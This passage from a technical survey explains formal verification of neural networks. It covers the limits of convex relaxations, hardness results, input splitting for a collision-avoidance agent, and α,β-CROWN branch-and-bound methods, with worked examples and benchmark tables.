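The triangle's size depends on l and u, and loose values in early layers loosen the bounds in every later layer. To reach the limit for each image, Salman and colleagues therefore solved two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for each end of its range, and then one more for each wrong label. The programs within a layer are independent, so a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes could work on them in parallel.

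They compared the result with Wong and Kolter's greedy algorithm and with an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. They also ran a gradient attack, which searches for a misclassified image within the radius. The classifiers recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Some were trained normally, some on attacked images, and some to make Wong and Kolter's bounds tight.

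The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is an ℓ∞ radius. The attack gives a lower bound on the percentage of test images that can be misclassified, and the other three methods give proven upper bounds.

| Training | ε | Attack: at least | Exact solver: at most | Triangle program: at most | Greedy: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
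| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| For tight bounds | 0.4 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 87.9 |

The triangle program improves on the greedy bound in every case, but for the first three networks most of the gap between the bound and the attack result remains. A weak attack cannot explain all of this gap, because at ε = 0.02 the exact solver proved that at most 13.5 percent of images were vulnerable. The triangle's bound of 26.4 percent is therefore at least 12.9 points too high. For the ordinary network, the gap between attack and triangle grew from 16 to 45 points when the radius increased by half. The exact solver also performed poorly on this network, and its upper figure includes the images it had not settled within the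 hour.

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify around each of ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest successful attack they found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained for tight bounds, and between 1.5 and 2 for all the CIFAR-10 networks. The sample is small, and the true robust radius could be anywhere between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack. Still, solving the triangle program exactly changed the certified radius only slightly.

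CARRL's comparison with a linear program had given a similar result for a network with two uncertain inputs. Neither result implies that every network has loose bounds, because networks can be trained to have tight ones.

### Using a unit's own inputs

The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, its weighted sum, and ignores the values that went into the sum. Take an action worth Q = 1 − max(x, y), with x and y each between 0 and 1. Its true worst case is 0. A network can compute the maximum as

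max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, and its chord is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the maximum, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, so the certified bound on Q is −0.5. The ReLU outputs 0 at that point, but the triangle relaxation allows anything up to 1/2 because other states give the ReLU a different input and produce higher outputs.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network, however it is written, can compute the maximum of two numbers and have exact triangle-relaxation bounds on every box of inputs. They found this surprising because the maximum never decreases when either number rises, so its range over a box is given by its values at two corners.

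Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the ReLU in terms of the values that feed it. In the example, they obtain two upper bounds instead of the chord:

ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y

Adding y to both sides of the second bound gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, which is exact. In general, their inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains a single ReLU's inputs and output when each input has its own limits. The improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

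A unit with d inputs may need as many as ⌈d/2⌉ × C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) inequalities, which is 2 for d = 2 but about 6 × 10¹⁹ for d = 64. Because that is too many to list, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues start from a tentative solution, find the inequality it violates most, add that one and solve again. Finding the inequality takes time proportional to d. Their algorithm OptC2V does this with a linear program. FastC2V instead replaces some of CROWN's chords with better inequalities and repeats the fast backward pass.

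They tested both on the first 1,000 test images for each of several networks, leaving out images the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time for each.

| Method | MNIST, six layers of 100 units, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, nine layers of 200 units, ε = 0.015 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's lines | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
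| Triangle program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| Attack found nothing | 842 | 911 | 482 |

FastC2V was faster than the triangle program on all seven networks and certified more images on all but one. The exception was a large network trained to be easy to certify, where the triangle program already did well. So the barrier applies only to methods that use a ReLU's weighted sum and nothing else, and a fast method can avoid it. But on the deeper MNIST networks, even OptC2V certified little more than half of the images that withstood the attack, and it took minutes or nearly an hour per image.

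### Joining several units

OptC2V still treats each ReLU separately. A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link several ReLUs to exclude combinations of outputs that no input produces. One such method, kPoly, certified 441, 506 and 399 images on the three networks in the table, about as many as OptC2V.

Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions of a single input some ReLU network can compute with exact bounds on every interval. With plain interval arithmetic, this is possible for functions that only rise or only fall, but no network achieves it for |s|. With CROWN's lines or the triangle, it is also possible for all convex functions, whose slope never decreases. With multi-neuron constraints, one hidden layer is enough for every piecewise linear function.

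These theorems concern exact bounds, but a small error may be acceptable. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's exact bounds. That network may be very large, and training may not produce it.

With several inputs and several layers, multi-neuron relaxations have a limit of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, demonstrate it with a small network whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1. After the first layer, the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute

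|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

which is at least 1 for every possible pair. But any convex set that contains the ends of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. The true minimum is therefore 1, while even a relaxation that handles all the units of a layer together cannot certify more than 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the gap 1,000.

Linking layers as well as units removes the gap in this example, but not in general. Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation that jointly handles any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 percent has an arbitrarily large error on some network. The proof inserts layers that copy their input, until the parts that need to be considered together are too far apart for the relaxation to handle jointly. The researchers had the proofs checked in the language Lean.

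They also show two ways to get exact bounds. One adds layers that clip the output to its true range, which is impractical because that range must be known beforehand. The other divides the input set into parts that stay convex as they pass through the network. In the worst case, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never requires more parts than a relaxation that treats each unit separately, and for some networks it requires exponentially fewer.

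### Semidefinite bounds and SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite relaxations represent how units vary together by adding variables for the products of their values. For n units, these form a matrix with n² entries, and the computing time grows roughly with n³. The resulting bounds are often tight, but *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as impractical above about 10,000 units. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one unit.

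SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming to derive a better constant for CROWN's linear bounds when the perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball. CROWN and Fast-Lin both choose their bounds for the box that encloses the ball, so they also account for the box's corners, which lie outside the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the bounds but computes the constant for the ball itself. This requires one extra parameter per layer instead of n².

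For example, let Q = −ReLU(x) − ReLU(y), with (x, y) anywhere in a disc of radius 1 around zero. The chords for the enclosing square give

Q ≥ −(x + y)/2 − 1

and the lowest value of this line over the disc is −1.71. SDP-CROWN proves that the constant can be −0.71 instead of −1, so the bound becomes −1.41. This is the true minimum, at x = y = 0.71. With n such units in place of two, the constant improves by a factor of √n.

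Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine image classifiers, using the first 200 test images for each. The largest CIFAR-10 network had about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, and the ℓ2 radius was 8/255. CROWN with optimised slopes certified 2.5 percent of the images, in 47 seconds each. Adding branch and bound raised this to 5 percent, in 289 seconds. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 percent, in 73 seconds. The upper bound for any method, found by adversarial attack, was 72.5 percent.

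However, a much simpler method also did well on this network, certifying 47.5 percent of the images in about a second of computation in total. It multiplies the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep this product small, so ordinary networks may give less favourable results.

A full semidefinite relaxation finished only on the smallest network, an MNIST classifier tested at a radius of 1.0. The relaxation certified 53 percent of the images, out of a possible 54, and took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image but certified only 32.5 percent, so it was much looser than the full relaxation on this network. The triangle program certified 9 percent.

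SDP-CROWN corrects a defect in CROWN's linear bounds that does not arise when the input set is a box, as it is when an agent has a separate error limit for each sensor coordinate. SDP-CROWN is more relevant to agents with a limit on total error, such as those that know a position to within a given distance in any direction.

### How hard the exact problem is

An exact method avoids the convex relaxation barrier, but it cannot be fast for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. One pass through the network can confirm that a Q-value falls below some threshold at a given state, but deciding whether the set contains such a state is NP-complete.

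Even approximating the largest safe radius is hard in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the coordinates' errors. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of units. For a sense of scale, ln n is about 9 for 10,000 units, although the theorem describes growth as n increases rather than any particular network. Typical cases can be easier, as Fast-Lin's results on small classifiers suggest.

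More recent work asks whether the problem becomes easy when few inputs are uncertain. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse a simple exact algorithm that lists every region in which the network is linear. The first layer's ReLUs switch on or off along straight cuts through the input space. Within each resulting region, the second layer's ReLUs also switch along straight cuts, and so on. The algorithm then solves one small linear program in each final region. With d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n units in each, the time is about

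n^((ℓ−1)d)

times a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a fixed number of layers and inputs, this is polynomial in the width. But every additional input multiplies the time by n^(ℓ−1), which is 4,096 for two hidden layers of 64 units.

Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ. Under this hypothesis, the number of inputs must stay in the exponent of the running time. Approximating the network's maximum within any constant factor is just as hard. The same holds for a Q-value's minimum, because reversing the signs of the output weights turns a minimum into a maximum.

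Depth can make verification hard even for a network with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for deep networks of width 4 whose only input lies between 0 and 1. Verification is easy at width 1, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. With a few units per layer, a network can fold the input range repeatedly, and each fold can double the number of linear pieces. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for width-4 networks with four inputs, where both the input set and the set of forbidden outputs are convex. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) suggests that hard cases do not require finely tuned weights.

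### Small control networks

These theorems describe how the worst case grows as networks gain inputs or layers. They don't imply that a particular small network is hard to analyse, and many control networks have few inputs and few layers. Inputs that the agent knows exactly don't count towards d, because their values only change the offsets in the first layer.

CARRL's cartpole network has eight hidden units, which have at most 2⁸ = 256 on/off combinations, so computing an action's exact worst case takes at most 256 small linear programs, however large ε is. The collision-avoidance network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and two of its inputs are uncertain. Sixty-four lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions, and the second layer can divide each of those into at most 2,081, so there are at most 4.3 million regions. Checking that many regions is feasible a few times before release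 but not at every step.

A small perturbation set crosses only some of these lines. If it leaves 10 units undecided in each layer, there are at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions. If the other agent's velocity is also uncertain, the number of uncertain inputs rises from two to four, and the limit rises to about 149,000 regions for 10 undecided units per layer and to 460 billion if all 64 are undecided. An exact answer therefore takes more computation as ε grows and as more coordinates become uncertain. If every pixel of a Pong screen is uncertain, listing the regions is infeasible.

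## Splitting the input set: GSG-CROWN in collision avoidance

Relaxations lose precision as the perturbation set grows, so one remedy is to split the set into boxes, called cells, bound the Q-value in each cell and take the lowest bound. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, tried this on CARRL's collision-avoidance task. They attributed CARRL's poor performance under large uncertainty partly to Fast-Lin's loose bounds, so their method is a direct attempt by CARRL's first author to handle a larger radius.

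### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

In the earlier one-ReLU example, action A has value ReLU(s) and action B has value −0.3. With s between −1 and 1, the parallel lower line puts A's worst case at −0.5, so the agent wrongly picks B. Splitting the range at 0 makes the bounds exact, because the ReLU is a single straight line in each half. It outputs 0 in the left half and s, which is at least 0, in the right half. The lower of the two bounds is A's true worst case, 0, so the agent picks A however large the radius is.

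This cut makes the bound exact because it falls on the kink. A program that always cuts cells in half will usually miss the kink, but the bound still improves. For a single ReLU whose input covers a cell of width w, the minimum of the parallel line is at most w/4 below the minimum of the ReLU. Halving the cell that contains the kink therefore halves this limit, and the bound is already exact on the other cells.

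Interval bounds improve more slowly than linear bounds as the input set is cut into cells. For Q = ReLU(s) − s/2, whose true worst case is 0, interval bounds give −ε/2 on the half from 0 to ε, even though the ReLU is linear there. Cutting this half into n equal cells raises the bound to −ε/(2n), which stays below 0 for every n, whereas linear bounds are exact once the set is cut at 0. Earlier work had mostly developed rules for cutting the set separately from methods for bounding each cell, and Everett, Habibi and How combined the best rules with the best methods.

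They also prove that splitting helps, but only for a single layer without ReLUs, bounded by intervals. With two outputs, halving the input set along one input removes half of the excess area that unlimited splitting along that input could remove, and halving each piece again removes another quarter. The proof concerns the area of the set of possible outputs rather than the lower bound on one action's value.

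Splitting a cell can make the bound worse when CROWN chooses its slopes in the usual way. Suppose Q = ReLU(s) − s, and s lies between −1 and 1.5. CROWN gives ReLU's lower line a slope of 1 and finds the exact minimum of Q, which is 0. Splitting at the midpoint creates a left cell from −1 to 0.25, where CROWN switches to a slope of 0 and the bound falls to −0.25. Keeping the larger cell's bound whenever it is higher fixes this, since that bound also holds in both halves.

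### Greedy simulation-guided partitioning

A uniform grid spends most of its computation on cells that have no effect on the worst case. An existing method, simulation-guided partitioning (SG), uses random samples to decide which cells it can leave alone. Everett, Habibi and How changed the order in which it cuts the others and called the result greedy simulation-guided partitioning, or GSG. GSG-CROWN is the version that bounds each cell with CROWN. To find a lower bound on one action's value, it works as follows:

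1. Draw random states from the perturbation set and compute their Q-values. The true worst case cannot be higher than the lowest of these.
2. Compute a certified bound for the whole set, which is the first cell.
3. Find the cell whose bound lies furthest below the lowest sampled value, cut it in half and bound both halves.
4. Repeat step 3 until the time runs out or no cell's bound lies below the lowest sampled value.
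5. Return the lowest bound among the remaining cells, or the lowest sampled value if that is lower.

The overall bound is the lowest bound of any cell, so it can rise only when the cell with that bound is split. GSG always splits that cell next, while SG splits the cell it added to its list most recently, which may be a different one.

For example, suppose the agent in the one-ReLU problem observes 0.5 with a radius of 1, so s lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Any sample with a negative s gives A a value of 0. The table shows the algorithm's steps with the parallel lines as the bounding method.

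| Bounds computed | Cells | Certified bound of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.375 | −0.3 | B |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.3 | A |
| 5 | −0.5 to 0, 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | −0.3 | A |

One cut is enough to correct the decision. The right-hand cell, where A is worth at least 0.5, needs no further work.

The bound in every row is sound, so the agent can stop at any time. Each cut splits a cell in half, so the cells still cover the whole perturbation set. The true state lies in one of them, and its Q-value is at least that cell's bound. The samples affect only where the algorithm cuts and when it may stop. If they miss the worst state, the algorithm may make unnecessary cuts, but its bound is still sound.

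The samples also limit how loose the bound can be, because the true worst case lies between the certified bound and the lowest sampled value. An agent could therefore stop early once one action's certified bound exceeds the lowest sampled value of every other action, since the exact worst-case rule must then choose that action too. In the table, this happens after three bounds, when A's bound is still 0.25 too low.

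In a test on a random network with two inputs and 50 hidden units, GSG-CROWN split the input square into 280 cells in two seconds. It overestimated the area of the set of possible outputs by 1.8 percent. This error was at least 79 percent smaller than that of SG with CROWN, and 95 percent smaller than that of SG with intervals.

Another test used a small network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from two joint angles, each between 60 and 120 degrees. When both methods used intervals, the greedy order alone reduced SG's error by 80 percent. The reduction reached 96 percent with a variant that also replaced intervals with CROWN. This variant first sets aside a large region whose outputs stay within the sampled range, then applies GSG to the rest.

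### The collision-avoidance run

For collision avoidance, Everett, Habibi and How trained a Q-network, again using exact measurements. The network had 11 inputs and the same hidden layers and number of actions as CARRL's. They then let the other agent's position be uncertain by ±0.5 metres along each axis at every step. CARRL's average reward had already dropped sharply at a radius of about 0.2 metres, and the square of possible positions has more than six times the area at 0.5 metres.

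With bounds computed over the whole square at once, the vehicle made a wide detour and took 9 seconds to reach its goal. With GSG-CROWN, it took 7 seconds and still avoided the other agent. The paper's abstract and conclusion report a 22 percent improvement in navigation efficiency, which matches the reduction from 9 seconds to 7. The figure therefore seems to come from this one run, as the paper reports no average over several runs and no collision rate.

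A single run is not enough to show that the vehicle would usually be faster or that it would collide no more often. CARRL's earlier tests, which averaged over hundreds of trials, found that less caution could mean more collisions. Testing Fast-Lin with a smaller radius would also help, because its loose bounds have much the same effect as a somewhat larger ε. A Fast-Lin agent with a radius of 0.3 metres might also have arrived in 7 seconds, although its guarantee would no longer cover an error of 0.5 metres.

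Still, the run suggests that loose bounds cause some of the agent's caution at a large radius. In CARRL's own comparison, a linear program gave slightly tighter bounds than Fast-Lin but hardly changed the reward. Splitting can bring the bounds much closer to the true worst case, and in this run it visibly changed the route. It does not remove the other sources of caution, because the agent still plans for the worst position in the square and still relies on the network's estimates there.

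The time limit matters more here than in a check before release. Everett and colleagues measured 1.85 milliseconds per pass for CARRL. At that speed, bounding 100 cells one after another would take about 0.2 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 20 centimetres. The two seconds allowed in the robot-arm test would be too long for most decisions, but bounding many cells in parallel would reduce the time needed.

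### From two uncertain inputs to four

Everett, Habibi and How also compared methods on four types of network, allowing each method up to 100 bound computations and averaging over 10 random networks of each type. For a deep network with two uncertain inputs, splitting reduced the error of the lower bound from 0.896 to 0.000054, a factor of about 17,000. For a network with four uncertain inputs, the error fell only from 4.51 to 0.50, a factor of nine.

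Every cut requires two new bounds, so 100 computations produce about 50 cells. That is enough for seven slices along each of two inputs, but fewer than three along each of four. The four-input network also had a different shape, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 10 outputs, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole difference. All these networks had random weights, so the figures may not hold for a trained Q-network.

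The greedy order does not always matter much. In one test, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of inputs, had two uncertain inputs at the last time step. The error was 0.0156 with plain intervals, 0.0024 with SG and 0.0018 with GSG.

With ten slices per input, a grid has 100 cells for two inputs and 10,000 for four. Adaptive cutting avoids many of these cells, but the number it still needs also grows with the number of inputs. In a two-input grid, the kink of a first-layer ReLU is a straight line that crosses at most 19 of the 100 cells. With four inputs, the kink of a ReLU that depends equally on all of them can cross 2,623 of the 10,000. Even a single cut through each of Pong's 28,224 inputs would produce 2²⁸²²⁴ cells, a number with 8,497 digits.

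Everett concludes in his 2021 tutorial that splitting works best when the network has few inputs, or when only a few of them are uncertain. The collision-avoidance agent has 11 inputs, but only two are uncertain, so only those two need to be split. If the neighbour's velocity is uncertain too, four inputs need splitting. A robot that tracks five pedestrians, each with an uncertain position, has ten uncertain inputs, and dividing each into ten slices would make 10 billion cells.

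Splitting can still work on a large input if the uncertainty is simple. Everett suggests projecting high-dimensional inputs onto fewer dimensions, and CARRL's Pong test did something similar by hand when it checked eight possible ball heights instead of every combination of pixel values. This works only when a few numbers can describe all the possible errors.

### Newer ways to split

More recent verifiers can handle many more cells. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the α,β-CROWN program splits inputs. The program bounds tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor, discards those that already satisfy the required condition, and splits the rest. It can also compute the tightest bounds it finds within a time limit, which is what an agent like CARRL needs. The default limit is 360 seconds, but users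 can set a shorter one or cap the number of rounds.

The program also has a better rule for choosing which input to cut. The obvious choice is the longest side of the cell, but if one input is in metres and another in radians, the longest side depends on the units. The alternative uses the linear lower bound that CROWN has just computed. It multiplies the size of each input's coefficient by the width of the cell along that input, and cuts where the product is largest. In the two-input example used earlier to explain CARRL's arithmetic, the lower bound was

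Q ≥ 1.5x + 0.5y − 0.875

with x between 0.5 and 1.5 and y between −0.25 and 0.25. The products are 1.5 for x and 0.25 for y, so the rule cuts x. This raises the certified bound from −0.25 to −0.125, while cutting y would raise it to −0.15. Li, Zhong and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it does not always do better.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reduces the number of cuts by removing parts of a cell that need no further checking. Suppose the goal is only to prove that the Q-value in this example stays above −0.2. The linear bound already proves this wherever 1.5x + 0.5y exceeds 0.675. Any unsettled state must have x below about 0.533, because y is at least −0.25, and y below −0.15, because x is at least 0.5. The remaining box has less than 1 percent of the original area. Every ReLU is decided in it, so one more bound shows that Q is at least 0 there, which completes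 the proof without any cuts.

On some benchmarks, this clipping, combined with related improvements to the bounds inside the network, reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96 percent. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) also shrinks the input set around the states that may still be unsafe, but uses a different representation of sets. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves work by reusing what a solver learns about a cell when checking the smaller cells cut from it. Its tests include spacecraft controlled by deep reinforcement learning.

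These improvements raise the practical limit on the number of uncertain inputs only slightly. 10,000 cells allow 100 slices along each of two inputs, ten along each of four, or about three along each of eight. A 96 percent reduction is a factor of 25, which at ten slices per input allows one additional input and part of a second. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of subproblems still grows exponentially. Froese and colleagues' hardness result makes it unlikely that a better cutting rule could prevent this growth for every network.

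*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (late 2026) still uses a simple rule: it refines its grid by cutting every box along its longest side, which doubles the number of boxes each time. *BernBRS* (2026) instead estimates which cut will tighten the bounds most, and may cut the range of a few neurons rather than an input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, also split both states and neurons, but across many time steps. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) had already developed a rule for when and where to cut in that setting, in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle to verifying these systems.

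## α,β-CROWN: optimised bounds with branch and bound

Cutting the input set into cells works well when two inputs are uncertain but badly when many are. The α,β-CROWN program can also split a problem at a single ReLU inside the network, and it optimises its linear bounds for each problem. The program is developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. Its results therefore give a good idea of how much tighter the bounds can get with more computing time.

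### Slopes tuned to the problem (α)

CROWN usually picks the slope α of its lower line αz from each unit's own range. α-CROWN instead uses gradient ascent to find slopes that raise the certified lower bound. It starts with some slope for every unit, computes the bound, and works out how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly. It then adjusts all the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

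In the one-ReLU example, action A is worth ReLU(s), action B is worth −0.3, and s lies between −ε and ε. With a lower line of slope α,

certified lower bound of A = −αε

Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives a lower bound of −ε/2 on A's value, so the agent switches to B when ε exceeds 0.6. Gradient ascent lowers the slope to 0, where the bound equals the true worst case and the agent keeps A at every radius. If A is worth ReLU(s) − s/2 instead, the bound is −|α − 1/2|ε, and gradient ascent settles at a slope of 1/2. Tuning the slope therefore gives exact bounds for both functions, which neither Fast-Lin nor CROWN's usual rule does.

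Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a line that stays below the ReLU, so the bound is sound after each step and the program can stop after any of them. In one group of experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran 20 steps per bound. Each step recomputes the bound, so this takes at least 20 times as much computation as CROWN.

However, tuning the slopes cannot raise the bound above the one from the triangle program. The line αz is a weighted average of the triangle relaxation's two lower lines, 0 and z, so the triangle's constraints already imply the lower bound αz for every choice of α. The convex relaxation barrier therefore still applies.

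### Splitting a unit instead of an input

A relaxation loses precision only at undecided units, so the program removes them one at a time by splitting the problem into two subproblems. In one, the unit's input z is at least 0 and the ReLU outputs z; in the other, z is at most 0 and the ReLU outputs 0. The unit is exactly linear in each. With k undecided units, settling the question takes at most 2ᵏ subproblems, and often far fewer.

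This cut goes exactly through the kink, whereas halving an input usually misses it. The number of possible cuts also depends on the number of undecided units, not directly on the number of uncertain inputs, so the method can be used on images. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues split inputs for the aircraft and control problems, and units for the image classifiers.

But splitting a unit can make the bound worse if the program does nothing else. In the first subproblem of the one-ReLU example, where s ≥ 0, the program replaces ReLU(s) by s. The formula for minimising a linear function over a ball then returns −ε, which is lower than the −ε/2 that Fast-Lin obtained without splitting. This happens because the formula minimises over the whole perturbation set, and its minimum is at s = −ε, outside the subproblem.

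### A multiplier for each split (β)

β-CROWN carries the split into the bound by means of a penalty. Suppose A·s + Γ is a linear lower bound on the Q-value in the subproblem where z(s) ≥ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the program can use

certified lower bound = min [A·s + Γ − β·z(s)], the minimum running over all s in B

For the subproblem where z(s) ≤ 0, the sign in front of β is plus.

This is sound because z(s) is at least 0 at every state in the subproblem, so subtracting β·z(s) can only lower the expression, which therefore stays below the Q-value. Minimising over all of B, including states outside the subproblem, can only lower the result further. The argument works for any non-negative β. The program raises the bound by gradient ascent on β and the slopes together, resetting any negative β to 0, and the bound is valid after every step.

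In the example, the expression to minimise is s − βs, and its minimum is −|1 − β|ε. With ε = 1, setting the multiplier β to 0, 0.5 and 1 gives bounds of −1, −0.5 and 0, the last of which is exact. Setting β to 1.5 gives −0.5, which is loose but still sound. The other subproblem has a bound of 0 from the start, so with β = 1 the lower of the two bounds is 0, which is A's true worst case.

When the unit is in the first hidden layer, z(s) is a linear function of the state and the formula applies directly. For a deeper unit, the backward pass adds the penalty to that unit's coefficient and continues through the earlier layers as usual, so the result is still a linear function of the state. Each further split adds a multiplier.

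### Cutting planes

Splits treat units one at a time, although the state of one unit often determines the state of another. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two inputs:

f = ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7)

with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. Both units are undecided. If the first is inactive, x₁ is at most 7x₂ − 6, and the input of the second cannot exceed −3. So the second unit is inactive whenever the first is.

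Such a fact can be written as an inequality. Each undecided unit gets a switch p, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. The triangle relaxation in effect lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, all real states satisfy p₂ ≤ p₁, but the relaxation also allows p₂ = 0.5 with p₁ = 0.1. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that excludes impossible fractional combinations like this one without excluding any real state. It helps when the relaxation's worst case would otherwise violate it.

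GCP-CROWN adds cuts to the bound the way β-CROWN adds splits, with a non-negative multiplier for each, so the same argument proves it sound. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the cuts for GCP-CROWN come from a commercial integer-programming solver. BICCOS derives cuts from subproblems that the program has already settled. For example, if the program has proved that an action's value stays above 0.2 whenever units 5 and 9 are both active, any state with a lower value must have at least one of them inactive. The program can then add the cut p₅ + p₉ ≤ 1 to every other subproblem.

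The benefit varies between networks. For one MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, β-CROWN certified 71 percent of the images, GCP-CROWN 71.5 percent and BICCOS 76 percent. No method could have certified more than 76.5 percent. For a larger CIFAR-10 classifier with a radius of 2/255, the three methods certified 47, 49.5 and 51 percent, and the upper limit was 65 percent.

### Tightening the limits inside the network

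Branch-and-bound verifiers usually compute the limits l and u of each ReLU's input once, at the start, because updating them for every subproblem takes too long. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a three-hidden-layer network, where a full update can take 10 seconds per subproblem. The limits therefore stay as wide as for the whole perturbation set, even when a subproblem covers only a small part of it.

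Clip-and-Verify updates the units' limits with less computation. After shrinking the input box, as it does when it splits inputs, it can reuse the linear bounds already computed for each unit. This step, called relaxed clipping, takes 0.3 seconds in the same example. Complete clipping improves the limits of selected units directly, using each constraint from a split or an earlier bound. For a single constraint, the best limit depends on one multiplier, whose exact value the program finds by sorting the few points where the slope of the formula changes. For several constraints, it adjusts the multipliers one at a time.

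In the two-input example, the goal is to prove that f is never negative. CROWN's lower bound on f over the whole box is −3.17. In the subproblem where the first unit is inactive, complete clipping gives an upper bound of −3 on the second unit's input. Both units then output 0, so f is 0 and this subproblem needs no further splits. In the other subproblem, f = −1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so no bounding method could prove the claim there.

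A general linear-programming solver could compute the same limits, but much more slowly. On a difficult ACAS Xu problem, it took about 2.5 seconds per round, while complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, with an average error of 0.00085.

### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

Zhou and colleagues first tested clipping on problems that the program solves by splitting inputs. The quadrotor benchmark is about whether a small drone's controller is stable, and the computer-systems benchmark includes networks that look up database entries. The table gives the total number of subproblems and total time for the instances each version solved.

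| Benchmark | Uncertain inputs | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 6 | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems | 1 to 308 | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The 96 percent reduction in subproblems comes from the quadrotor benchmark, where complete clipping reduced the running time by only 27 percent because each remaining subproblem took longer. On the computer-systems benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80 percent more time. For an agent with a deadline, running time matters more than the number of subproblems. With clipping, the program solved only one more instance, from ACAS Xu, which took 7 seconds with clipping and exceeded the time limit without it.

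The gains were more visible on image classifiers, where the program splits units. The table shows the number of instances proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

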